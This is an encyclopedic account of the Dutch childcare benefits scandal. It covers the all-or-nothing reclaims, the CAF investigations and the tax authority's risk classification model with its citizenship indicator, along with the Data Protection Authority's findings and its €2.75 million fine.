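# The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the tax authority's risk classification model

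## How parents who received childcare benefit came to be treated as fraudsters

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the Tax Administration (Belastingdienst) wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters between 2005 and 2019 and demanded that they repay their childcare benefit, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning risk classification model to help choose which applications its staff checked. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

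The usual figure of 26,000 is the number of parents the authority wrongly accused over all those years, and does not include their children. It is not the number of people the model selected, since the model came into use eight years after the benefit began.

### How the benefit worked

Childcare benefit (*kinderopvangtoeslag*) is a state payment towards the cost of childcare for families in which every parent works, studies or follows a civic integration course. It covers between 33.3% and 96% of the hourly price, depending on the parents' joint income and the number of children, up to a maximum rate and 230 hours per child per month. Parents must pay the rest, their "own contribution", as a condition of the benefit. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment made the rules, and the benefits office (Toeslagen), then part of the Tax Administration, granted, paid and reclaimed the money.

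The office paid benefits in advance, based on parents' own estimates of their income and childcare hours, and corrected the amounts afterwards. Debts were therefore common even among parents who had done nothing wrong. Van Tuyll, a senior childcare official, testified under oath to a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that an error of half an hour a day could add up to €1,200 over a year. She also said that 15% of parents had to repay large sums although they met every condition. Her testimony is in the committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020). Because the state covered a larger share of the costs for poorer families, parents with the lowest incomes received the largest benefits and had the largest debts.

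The law did not allow exceptions for hard cases. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would let the office depart from the standard rules. The cabinet declined, arguing, in the Tweede Kamer committee's paraphrase, that an office with so many payments to make had to work like a machine, and exceptions would be sand in the gears.

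### From a check to a debt

Parents could come under scrutiny through a manual check of a single application or a suspicion about the agency that arranged the childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the office suspended the benefit of parents whom the model had selected and asked them for more evidence that they were entitled to it. Parents who tried to find out which document was missing or which detail was wrong often got no answer. In 2013 the office's managers decided not to send reminders to parents who had not supplied their documents.

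The office then applied what Dutch officials and lawyers call the all-or-nothing approach. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, or if their paperwork had a gap, the office set their benefit for the whole year to zero and reclaimed every advance. In 2019, an advisory committee led by former minister Piet Hein Donner gave as examples a missing week in the record of hours, a missing payslip for one month, and a missing contract signature that the wording of the law did not require.

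Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the parents receive €9,600 in benefit, leaving them to pay €400 themselves, but they have proof of paying only €300 of that. A proportional rule would grant 96% of the €9,900 they demonstrably paid, which is €9,504, and the office would reclaim €96. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it reclaimed the full €9,600, a hundred times as much, from parents who had already spent the money on childcare.

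A parent with such a debt could ask for a personal payment plan. The Tax Administration would set a monthly sum the family could afford and stop collecting the remainder after two years, although for three more years it could still offset the debt against benefits and tax refunds. It refused this plan to anyone whose debt it attributed to intent or gross negligence (*opzet/grove schuld*). These parents were left with a standard arrangement of 24 equal monthly instalments, which would be €400 a month for the family in the example. Amnesty International instead describes the debts as payable immediately and in full. The parliamentary committee's account, which describes the instalments, is more detailed, but the difference may have meant little to a family on a low income. Parents who missed the instalments risked the seizure of their car or the forced sale of their home, and in principle collection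 had no end date. Debt counsellors could also turn parents away because they had been labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence.

Staff gave the label easily. Officials told the state secretary for finance in 2019 that the Tax Administration had previously refused about two thirds of requests for a personal plan on this ground, often without a second assessor. A common reason was that a parent had reported the end of childcare late. The office also used a threshold amount, and because childcare debts were large, the people labelled were mostly parents with this benefit. The €3,000 threshold often mentioned in accounts of the scandal comes from a memo of February 2016, in which officials proposed to label everyone with a higher childcare benefit debt automatically and without a check, to clear 7,000 requests quickly. It was still unknown whether the office ever did so when the Tweede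 Kamer committee finished its work.

The government later estimated that 25,000 to 35,000 people had been given the label between 2012 and 2019. This is a separate count from the similar figure of 26,000 wrongly accused parents. A review of a sample found the label unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020. Some of those were cases in which staff had recorded or explained their reasons badly, so the people involved were not necessarily all blameless. The review still shows that the office could seldom support the accusation, despite its heavy consequences.

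By September 2016, 20,000 parents had debts from childcare benefit reclaims that they could no longer pay off in a normal way. J.J.M. Uijlenbroek, the former head of the Tax Administration, acknowledged in a written statement (*Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek*, 2020) that the reclaims had plunged families into poverty and strained relationships. Amnesty International lists unemployment, evictions, mental illness and divorce among the consequences.

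### Why enforcement hardened

The strict reading of the rules dates from 2009, and pressure for it grew afterwards. The coalition agreements of 2010 and 2012 both promised action against fraud, during an economic crisis and heavy spending cuts. Van Baarle (2025) pointed out in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s*, a parliamentary motion against savings targets for fighting fraud, that the 2010 agreement aimed to save €180 million by fighting social security fraud.

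In the spring of 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The gang could do this because the benefits office paid first and checked later. Until 2011 its computer system had been too poor to check claims before payment, and checks could come up to five years afterward. The "Bulgarian fraud" did not involve childcare benefit, but it led to a stricter approach to all benefits. Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, visited the office and told the staff that his patience had run out. He announced more checks before payment and warned parliament that these could also affect honest citizens, for example by making them wait longer for their money.

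The office then gained a financial incentive through a plan that staff called the "fraud business case". It received €25 million a year for extra supervision and had to recoup that amount each year by preventing wrongful payments. From April 2014 it used the money to hire about a hundred people. Blankestijn, the office's director at the time, testified that the name was a bad choice, because the savings came from regular corrections of wrong applications. Correcting an honest mistake therefore helped to recoup the money just as stopping a fraud did. Managers used the business case as a target until 2019. In the last months of 2018 they moved staff from parents' objections to extra checks to meet it, so the office postponed its decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks. Donner's committee called the business case a wholly improper incentive that had led to a form of moral corruption. Weekers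 replied that there was nothing wrong with a business case as long as nobody used it as a target.

### CAF and the 232 families

In August 2013 senior managers of the Tax Administration set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to investigate "facilitators", people or firms that organised fraud for others. In childcare, these were usually childminding agencies. CAF could not stop anyone's benefit, but it investigated agencies and advised the benefits office. Until mid-2016 the office often responded with a "soft stop". It set a date on which the benefit of all the agency's clients would end, and each parent had until then to prove their entitlement.

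The managers knew that this would harm innocent people. When they evaluated CAF in February 2014, one of them, Blokpoel, described its targets as client lists that were 80% wrong and 20% right. He later testified that the percentages were assumptions, and the Tweede Kamer committee found no data to support them. The director-general accepted the approach anyway. At the same meeting, the managers lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

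The eleventh case, CAF 11, became the best known. It concerned Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The municipal health service had passed on two warnings about the agency in 2011, and CAF visited sixteen childminders at the end of 2013. On 10 April 2014 an employee who worked for both CAF and the benefits office's enforcement team ordered a stop to the benefits of about 300 parents, without giving an adequate reason on the form. CAF did not inspect the agency's books until the end of May. It then consulted the fiscal investigation service and the public prosecutor, and they concluded that there was no fraud at Dadim, but the benefits office still pursued the parents.

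Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, complained to the benefits office and then to the National Ombudsman. She had to go back to the office's complaints department before the Ombudsman opened an investigation in November 2016. His August 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), covered 232 of the families. He found that the office had stopped their benefits unlawfully, handled their objections far too slowly and left them in an impossible position for years, and he recommended compensation.

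By then the office had heard much the same from its own legal coordinator, Sandra Palmen. In March 2017, days after the Council of State ruled against the office in one of the CAF 11 cases, she wrote in a memo that the office had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. She also asked how objections could have been left untouched for two years. The managers did not take her advice. They invited González Pérez to talks about a solution, but she said they used the talks to ask for more documents. In September 2017 Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, told parliament in writing that there was no sign of needless harm to the parents. Under oath three years later, he called that answer idiotic.

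For a long time ministers believed CAF 11 was an isolated failure. Government auditors tested this and found that in 41 CAF cases the office had stopped benefits before it assessed the individual parents, according to the transcript of their hearing in parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een gesprek*, 2020).

### The courts

The courts applied the same rule to parents who challenged their decisions. The rule dated from 2009, when the benefits office asked the state advocate, the government's external lawyer, whether it could set the benefit to zero if a parent had paid none of their own share of the childcare costs. He advised assessing each case and lowering the benefit instead, but said the strict reading could be argued. The office chose the strict reading without putting the choice to ministers, and looked to the courts to confirm it.

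On 17 December 2012, Weekers agreed to a lenient offer for clients of De Appelbloesem, an agency that had let parents believe they did not have to pay any of the childcare costs themselves. The parents would pay their share after all and keep the rest of the benefit. Two days later, the Council of State upheld a full reclaim in one of these cases. Weekers's officials then told him that the law left no other option, and he gave way. Some of the parents later wrote to the minister of social affairs about debts of between €8,000 and more than €30,000. In later rulings, the court held that parents who could prove payment of only part of the costs had no right to a proportionally smaller benefit, and it excused only rounding differences.

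Legal scholars who appeared before the Tweede Kamer committee disagreed about whether the office could have taken a milder course. Bert Marseille, a professor of administrative law, was convinced that the Council of State would have accepted a proportional policy if the office had adopted one at the start. Sjoerd Zijlstra, who studied the case law for the committee, thought this possible but unlikely, since the Council had held that the statute itself required full repayment. On 23 October 2019 the Council reversed its position and ruled that the existing law did allow a proportional approach. Two weeks earlier, the responsible state secretaries had decided to work out a proportional rule, which took effect on 25 December.

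### Exposure and the fall of the cabinet

The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the affair to wide public attention in September 2018. Their questions also led the benefits office to re-examine the grounds for CAF 11, and in June 2019 the state secretary, Menno Snel, learned how weak those grounds were. That November, Donner's committee concluded that the office had treated the CAF 11 parents with "institutional bias", and in March 2020 it reported that the problem was much wider. The CAF 11 families were the first to receive compensation.

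*Ongekend onrecht*, the Tweede Kamer committee's report of 17 December 2020, concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the Tax Administration, but also the cabinet and parliament for passing a very harsh law, and the administrative courts for spending years explaining away the principles meant to protect citizens. It wrote that parents had not stood a chance. The committee's remit did not cover blacklists or risk profiles that used nationality, which the Dutch privacy regulator had investigated.

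Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a general election. In its reply to the report, the cabinet spoke of a "black page" in the history of Dutch government and a deep sense of shame. A later cabinet repeated these words in 2024 in its response to a second parliamentary investigation.

That second investigation was a full inquiry into fraud policy and public services, and it covered earlier years and looked beyond childcare. The title of its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), "Blind to people and law", states its main conclusion about the state. According to the speech given when the Tweede Kamer (2024) received the report, the state had violated fundamental rights, and people who fought back had no hope from the outset. The inquiry traced much of the misery to wrong choices in the design, application and amendment of the law. The investigators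 also found that parliament, which had appointed them, had failed, as the broadcaster EO reported that week.

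## How the risk classification model chose applications to check

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) published the fullest public account of the model in July 2020. Its report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, covers how the benefits office handled applicants' nationality. The AP questioned staff, inspected the office's systems and obtained eight versions of the model's scoring table, dated between March 2016 and April 2019.

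### From past applications to a score

Most applications for childcare benefit went through without an employee looking at them. The office's computer system calculated the benefit from the details the parent had entered and produced a draft decision. Once a month it turned the drafts into formal decisions and prepared the advances for payment. Before each monthly run, the office held back a small number of drafts for a manual check, and from 2013 it used the risk classification model to pick some of them. The office's director told the regulator that the aim was to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large repayments after the end of the year.

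Staff trained the model on past applications that the office had found to be correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. The model compared applications on several dozen indicators. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision by the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to fine the minister of finance, mentions indicators such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the number of children.

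Each round of training produced a scorecard, a table that assigns points to the possible values of each indicator. The office used the scorecard to give each of a month's new applications, and each change to an existing one, a risk score between 0 and 1. An application needed points on several indicators to score high. Employees then received the 100 applications with the highest scores. They could not see which indicators had produced a score, so they did not know where to look for an error. They could check the details themselves, phone the parents, invite them to the counter or write to ask for documents.

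As far as the documents show, "self-learning" meant that staff added new examples and retrained the model from time to time. Retraining could change the points and add or drop indicators without anyone rewriting the rules by hand. Four of the eight scorecards date from 2016, at three-month intervals, and the other four from the following two and a half years, which suggests that the model was updated periodically, not with every application. Staff decided which examples to add. Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for benefits, told parliament in written answers that, as of November 2020, they had never removed one (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2021).

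Much about the model remains secret. The regulator's description does not name the type of algorithm. Lenders usually derive the points in similar scorecards by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, but it is unclear whether the benefits office did the same. The description also does not state how many of the selected applications were wrong or how many wrong ones the model missed, and it reproduces only one line of one scorecard. Van Huffelen refused to publish the criteria, arguing that organised groups would use them to game the checks. Outsiders therefore cannot recalculate a parent's score or tell whether the model found more mistakes than a random draw would have.

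Some accounts of the scandal also list low income and an entry in FSV, the register of fraud signals, as indicators. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens named neither when it described the model, but this is only weak evidence that the model did not use them, because the regulator was investigating nationality and named few of the other indicators. When members of parliament asked about a connection between risk selection and FSV, van Huffelen announced further research without confirming or denying one. Even if low income was not an indicator, it could have affected the selection through characteristics that are more common among poorer families.

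### The citizenship indicator

For the indicator "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", the model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. It did not distinguish among non-citizens, so a German and a Ghanaian applicant received the same points for this indicator.

The published line, from the May 2018 scorecard, gives 8 points to the value "1" and to a missing or unknown nationality, and −1 to the value "0". The regulator did not explain the codes, but the office's director testified that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the estimated risk, so "1" presumably meant a non-citizen. The effect of the nine-point difference depends on the rest of the scorecard.

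Citizenship has some bearing on entitlement, since a foreign parent must live lawfully in the Netherlands to receive the benefit. But the model had no indicator for whether a citizen of another EU country had registered with a Dutch municipality, or whether other foreigners were lawfully resident. A non-citizen who met every condition therefore got the same points as one who did not.

Van Huffelen told the Tweede Kamer that the office had added the indicator because of the "Bulgarian fraud" and the risk of mistakes in foreign students' applications for housing benefit. Both concerns came from other benefits, but the office applied the indicator to parents who claimed childcare benefit. The minister of finance later conceded that the office had no proper objective grounds for the indicator.

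The Tax Administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, but it had not documented any training of the model before March 2016, so the regulator could confirm the indicator's use only from then until October 2018. By the middle of 2018, the indicator's weight had fallen so far that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications, and the office removed it. The Tax Administration said the weight fell because better public information and an improved application form had reduced the number of mistakes. The office removed the same indicator from its selection for housing benefit in April 2019.

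The director also testified that lacking Dutch citizenship was never enough by itself for a high score. That can be true even if the citizenship indicator determined who was checked, as an example shows. All its numbers are invented, and it adds fractions of the score directly, whereas the real scorecard used points.

| Contribution to the score (invented) | Family A, Dutch | Family B, not Dutch |
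|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Long distance to the childcare | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three children | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All other indicators | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Citizenship | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Suppose the hundredth-highest score that month is 0.80. Family B's application goes to an employee, and the family has to wait for its money, while the system automatically approves family A's otherwise identical application. The extra 0.05 would not have changed the result for a family that scored 0.30 on the other indicators. When an application's score was close to the cut-off, the indicator alone could decide whether an employee checked it.

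### Learning from earlier checks

A model trained on an office's past decisions learns to predict that office's decisions, not necessarily whether an application is wrong. If staff recorded applications as incorrect because of a missing payslip or signature, the model would have learned to flag applications from parents who have trouble with paperwork. It could also reproduce a bias in who was checked if the office treated one group's applications more harshly than another's.

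Suppose the training examples include 1,000 applications from citizens and 1,000 from non-citizens, and 100 in each group are really wrong. Then the office stops the benefits of all 100 clients of a suspected childminding agency, 80 of them non-citizens, and records every one of their applications as incorrect. The recorded error rate is now 120 in 1,020 for citizens, or 12%, and 180 in 1,080 for non-citizens, or 17%. Citizenship has become a useful predictor although the two groups make equally many mistakes. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

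According to minutes of the Tax Administration's fraud management team, files from CAF went into the risk selection model. The government at first told parliament that CAF findings had not served as input. Van Huffelen corrected this in November 2020, saying that the office had dropped a plan to feed in entire CAF files but had in some cases used the outcomes for individual CAF parents as training examples. The office was still working out how many.

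It is therefore documented that results from CAF cases reached the model. The claim that they made it harsher on non-citizens is an inference that can't be tested without the training data. The weight of the citizenship indicator fell over the years, which is evidence against this inference, because a self-reinforcing bias should have maintained or increased that weight. Other indicators could still have carried the bias after the weight of citizenship fell.

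Random checks help with this problem because they also find mistakes among people whom a model rates as low risk. The office already checked some randomly chosen applications, though van Huffelen did not say how many. By November 2020 it was no longer using the model, pending an assessment of the model's effects on data protection. Van Huffelen said that if the office used the model again, a fifth of the applications sent to employees would be chosen at random.

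### How many parents the model selected

At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected 3,100 in the 31 months from March 2016 to the end of September 2018. At the same rate, it would have selected 7,600 from January 2013 to April 2019, the date of the last scorecard the regulator obtained. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit, so the model would have selected roughly one in 500 each year. Even if all 7,600 selections had concerned different parents and the office had wrongly accused every one, they would make up less than 30% of the roughly 26,000 parents wrongly accused. The true share was probably much lower, since some parents must have passed the check and a family could be selected more than once.

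The figure of 100 applications a month is uncertain, because the office also wrote that employees in principle checked every application with a score above 0.8 and then added the highest-scoring applications below that threshold. The two descriptions agree only if no more than 100 applications a month scored above 0.8. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gave no monthly numbers in its account of the model, so many more than 100 may have scored above 0.8 in some months.

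This count excludes some other uses of the model. Between 2014 and 2016, the benefits office used it to help choose childminding agencies to investigate, a choice the office made jointly with municipalities and municipal health services. An investigation of an agency could affect many parents whose own applications had never scored high. CAF also occasionally looked up the scores of an agency's clients to see whether a fraud signal involved many high-risk applications. The Tax Administration maintained that CAF never used the model to find cases, only to add information to signals it had already received. Citizenship could still affect those investigations because it was one of the factors in the score.

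The consequences of being selected differed from those of a CAF investigation. According to the regulator's report, the office could hold back the draft decision, which delayed payment of the new benefit or the changed amount, and it paid any arrears once an employee had approved the application. Amnesty International cited the same page of the report when it stated that selection immediately suspended a parent's payments, which is a stronger claim than the page supports. Van Huffelen likewise told parliament that selection always delayed payment somewhat but that, unlike in some CAF cases, the office did not stop a benefit before the check. She concluded that parents selected by the model had not automatically faced the "institutional bias" that Donner's committee had found in CAF cases.

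Judging by its source's wording, Amnesty overstated the case. But for a family with a monthly childcare bill, a late benefit can be as hard to cope with as one that has stopped, and neither van Huffelen nor the regulator said how long the delay typically lasted. The greater danger was that once an employee had asked for documents, missing information could lead to a demand for full repayment, as in any other check. Van Huffelen acknowledged that the strict rules could have led to large corrections for these parents too. The size of the debt depended on the repayment rule, not on the model that had brought them to an employee's attention.

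She could not say how many parents the citizenship indicator in particular had harmed. She wrote that its effect on individuals was hard to trace.

### Parents of foreign origin

In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) measured whom the office had checked. Several dozen parents had complained to it that the office had discriminated against them because of their origin. They had little chance of proving this, because the office's decisions did not state why it had started a check. The Institute therefore demanded the data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and in 2018, and compared parents of foreign and Dutch origin.

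According to the full report, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), the researchers analysed the data at the benefits office, on its laptops. The office reviewed their code for errors but did not see their interpretation before publication. The results below are from the summary, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* They show how many times as often each measure affected parents of foreign origin, relative to the size of the group.

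| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| CAF investigation | 16.10 | ended |
| Selection by the risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Intent or gross negligence label | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| HOTHOR, a check on high benefit amounts | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Entry in FSV (indicative only) | 5.25 | 3.90 |
| Checks before the final award | 1.60 | 1.19 |

The FSV figures are weaker evidence than the others because the Institute could not tell whether people were in the register as a result of their application that year. The summary gives ratios but not the number of parents they are based on. Even so, the Institute found the differences large or persistent enough to presume indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. In individual complaints, the Tax Administration must now prove that it did not discriminate.

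The ratio of 8.39 is much higher than the "slightly greater chance" of selection that van Huffelen had described for non-citizens two years earlier, partly because the two comparisons used different groups. She compared people by citizenship, while the Institute compared them by origin, and many people of foreign origin are Dutch citizens whom the model counted as Dutch. The Institute's ratio also reflects the combined effect of all the indicators. When a model selects only the very highest scores, a modest difference between groups' scores leads to a large difference in their selection rates. For example, if the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is half a standard deviation higher, a cut-off that selects 2 in 1,000 people in the lower group selects almost 9 in 1,000 in the higher one.

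The model can be compared with HOTHOR (short for "high benefit, high risk" in Dutch), which the Institute describes as a check that selected applications with a high benefit amount. HOTHOR still selected parents of foreign origin 5.6 times as often in 2014, perhaps because more of them had low incomes, which bring higher benefits. Between 2014 and 2018, the ratio fell by 37% for HOTHOR and 32% for the model, so the shrinking weight of citizenship may not explain the model's improvement. Removing the citizenship indicator would probably have left much of the difference.

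The figures also support the view that the model accounted for a small part of all checks. Across all kinds of checks, parents of foreign origin faced one twice as often as other parents in 2014. That ratio is close to the 1.6 for checks before the final award and far below the ratios for the model, HOTHOR and CAF. This would be very unlikely unless checks before the final award were by far the most common.

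Nearly half of the parents whom the government has recognised as victims were born outside the Netherlands, according to a Statistics Netherlands analysis cited by the Institute. The analysis also found many single-parent and low-income families among those affected, according to ministers' answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022). These figures cover everyone the scandal harmed, regardless of how the office came to check them. The Institute measured the widest gap in CAF investigations, where people chose the targets.

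## What the Data Protection Authority found and why it imposed a fine

In April 2017, an informant told the Data Protection Authority (AP) that the benefits office was recording the second nationality of Dutch parents in spreadsheets. The informant suspected that the office also used nationality to decide whom to check. The AP received a similar tip in July.

The AP found that the office had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. It kept Dutch citizens' second nationality on file, it included citizenship as an indicator in the risk classification model, and it ran nationality queries when it looked for organised fraud. On 25 November 2021 the AP imposed a fine of €2.75 million on the minister of finance, who is legally responsible for the office's data.

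### An incorrect answer in 2017

The AP first asked the Tax Administration about the tip in writing. On 18 July 2017 the director-general replied that the Tax Administration had no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants, and that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019, 21 months later, the director of the benefits office conceded that the first answer was incorrect and the second incomplete.

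By then the AP had its own evidence. The National Ombudsman had begun an inquiry into the office's risk profiles in February 2018 and dropped it that December. The AP obtained the papers the Tax Administration had sent him, which showed that the office's main computer system still held second nationalities. On 25 April 2019, AP inspectors visited the office in Utrecht and saw an on-screen record of a person registered as both Dutch and Turkish.

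The Tax Administration remained slow to cooperate. It obtained three extensions for providing information due on 31 July 2019, and it still had not answered by 13 September, when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) used its legal powers to demand the information. In June 2020 the Tax Administration reported that it also ran a weekly query of new applications from internet addresses in certain countries, and that the results included nationality. The AP left this query out so that it could finish on time, according to its report, completed on 16 July 2020. The minister admitted the violations in September 2020, and the AP set the fine in November 2021.

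### Second nationalities on file

Until January 2014, the Dutch population register listed any second nationality a person had. Its successor lists only Dutch nationality for Dutch citizens. The AP's predecessor had advised this change in 2012 and had also recommended deleting the existing entries. The benefits office had copied the old entries into its own system and kept them there. That system covered everyone living in the Netherlands, whether or not they received a benefit.

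On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the system contained 1.4 million people with dual nationality. The Tax Administration could not establish how many of them were Dutch citizens who had applied for childcare benefit, but the share was probably small. In January 2020, after the office had deleted most of the entries, 110,000 people remained, and 3,400 of them (3%) had applied for the benefit. The office removed the last entries on 30 June 2020.

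### Nationality queries

On 9 July 2013, a few months after the "Bulgarian fraud" made the news, the office ordered a monthly list of the nationality of everyone involved in a benefit that year, including partners, children and other members of the household. By comparing the lists, staff could see whether applications from one nationality had suddenly increased. The Tax Administration said that an increase had no consequences by itself, but could lead to an investigation when combined with other facts, such as login details known from an earlier fraud case.

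It is unclear whether staff received the list every month. An employee had deleted the queries, citing the GDPR, and only one result turned up, in an employee's own files. That result breaks down the benefits paid in 2014 by well over a hundred nationalities, including one recipient from Fiji and one from Liechtenstein.

Staff also ran queries after a tip about a particular group, for example from a municipal health service about a childminding agency. They requested data on all the parents involved, such as their income, immigration date, bank accounts and nationalities. From 2014 they summarised the nationalities in an internal memo called a quick scan. The office believed that people who shared a family, a neighbourhood or a nationality were more likely to be part of an organised fraud.

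A 2016 quick scan of a childminding agency shows how little nationality data could add. The agency had incomplete contracts and did too few checks on its childminders. The memo listed eleven nationalities among the parents, although 96.1% of them were Dutch.

Between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019, the office ran 213 queries. All of them returned nationality, because the standard template included it whether or not anyone needed it. Some queries covered a few dozen applicants and others several hundred, but nobody has counted the total number of applicants. An employee had questioned the value of the nationality data early in 2018, and the office dropped it from the quick scans that April, but the queries kept collecting it for ten more months. Management formally ended the practice on 7 June 2019.

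The AP also read the minutes of meetings held from March 2018 to April 2019, at which staff discussed the quick scans, and found no case in which nationality had influenced their decisions. The office did not keep minutes before 2018, so the minutes provide little evidence about the years in which it pursued fraud most aggressively.

### The Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches

In two cases from 2014, the office searched for all applicants of a single nationality. The first began with false deductions for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people. Someone had filed the returns from one internet address, which the Tax Administration linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. An employee told the AP that the suspicion was that someone was exploiting Ghanaians, not that they were committing fraud themselves. In January 2014 the benefits office nevertheless requested data on everyone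 with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013. The AP never learned why a tip about at most 150 people had led to a search of all Ghanaian applicants.

The search returned about 6,000 people. The AP gave the number as 6,047 in its 2020 report and 6,074 in its decision on the fine, and both times described them as applicants for childcare benefit. That description is doubtful, because the surviving overview for 2014 lists only 127 Ghanaians with childcare benefit and 2,192 with any benefit. The search also included people with both Ghanaian and Dutch nationality, which could explain part of the gap, but the 6,000 may well include people who had applied only for other benefits.

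The office's own quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and indicated that a link with the neighbourhood was more likely. The Tax Administration said it had not investigated the Ghanaian applicants further, but the AP could not confirm this.

The second search followed a report that someone was again using two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud case. In February 2014 the office requested data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit between 1 June 2013 and 1 January 2014. An evaluation classed 246 of them, about two thirds, as risky, and the office decided to send them a "counter letter" (*baliebrief*).

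### Was the use of nationality necessary?

The AP applied the Dutch data protection act to the period before 25 May 2018 and the GDPR to the period after it. The relevant rules are largely the same. A public body may process personal data without consent if this is necessary for a task that the law has given it. Processing is necessary only if the intrusion is proportionate to the aim and there is no less intrusive way to achieve it (subsidiarity).

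Nobody disputed that paying childcare benefit and checking for fraud were public tasks. The AP also accepted that the office needed to know an applicant's nationality to decide on a claim, because a parent must be Dutch or live lawfully in the Netherlands. Making every parent prove this at a counter would have burdened them more. But a second nationality cannot affect a Dutch citizen's entitlement, so the office had no reason to keep a record of it.

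The citizenship indicator failed the subsidiarity requirement because a more precise one was possible. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposed an indicator based on whether the applicant was Dutch, was an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or was from elsewhere with a valid residence permit. "EU" here includes Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland. The table compares the two indicators.

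| Applicant without Dutch citizenship | Meets the residence condition | Extra risk under the office's indicator | Extra risk under the AP's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU citizen, registered with a municipality | yes | yes | no |
| EU citizen, not registered | no | yes | yes |
| Other nationality, valid permit | yes | yes | no |
| Other nationality, no valid permit | no | yes | yes |

The alternative also uses nationality and requires more data about the applicant. But the AP considered it less intrusive because a parent's treatment would depend less on nationality and more on whether they qualified.

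This reasoning has a gap, because the model was meant to find all kinds of mistakes, and an indicator of lawful residence would not help to find ones such as wrong childcare hours. The office could have argued that citizenship predicted other mistakes too, so the AP's alternative did not achieve the same aim. But it would have had to prove this, and the minister accepted the finding without trying to.

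The nationality queries failed on both proportionality and subsidiarity. The AP found nothing in the queries, the quick scans or the benefit laws to suggest that nationality helped to detect organised fraud. It held that the office should have looked at the number of applications from a nationality only when it had a concrete reason, instead of counting all of them periodically. The Tax Administration told the AP that its own fight against fraud had gone too far.

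The AP considered the model a form of profiling, which the GDPR does not forbid. It does restrict decisions that a computer makes alone based on a profile, but this restriction did not apply because an employee assessed each application the model selected.

### The discrimination test

Personal data must also be processed fairly, and the AP held that discriminatory processing is never fair. It used a test with four conditions, all of which must be met. Applied to the citizenship indicator, they are:

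1. **The cases are comparable.** Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were asking for the same benefit and differed only in citizenship.
2. **The office distinguished between them.** Lacking Dutch citizenship added to the risk score.
3. **The distinction put one group at a disadvantage.** Non-citizens had a greater chance of a manual check. The AP did not require proof that anyone had lost money.
4. **There was no reasonable and objective justification.** The indicator did not show whether someone was entitled to the benefit, and a more precise one was possible.

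The argument on the fourth condition is largely the same as the one about necessity, so the gap in that argument matters here too, but the office again had the burden of proof. The AP also cited the European Court of Human Rights, which allows different treatment based on nationality only for "very weighty reasons". The AP applied this stricter standard only to the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches, because each targeted a single nationality. It judged the indicator by the milder test and found that it still failed.

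The AP found all the nationality queries discriminatory and called the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches extremely improper. It found the storage of second nationalities unnecessary but not discriminatory. Amnesty International later challenged the AP's view on whether the office had also discriminated by race.

### How the fine came to €2.75 million

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million for violations of this kind, but the policy of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) sets much lower amounts. The policy placed unlawful processing in category III, with a standard fine of €525,000 and a maximum of €750,000. The AP raised all three fines to that maximum. It considered this too low for the two discriminatory uses, so it raised those fines to the category IV maximum of €1 million each. It did not impose separate fines for discrimination, because that would have punished the same facts twice.

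| Unlawful use | Period counted | Discriminatory | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second nationalities on file | January 2016 to June 2020 | no | €750,000 |
| Citizenship indicator | March 2016 to October 2018 | yes | €1,000,000 |
| Nationality queries | January 2016 to February 2019 | yes | €1,000,000 |

The AP counted only conduct from 1 January 2016, when it gained the power to fine these violations. This excluded the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches, which it had judged most severely, because they took place two years earlier.

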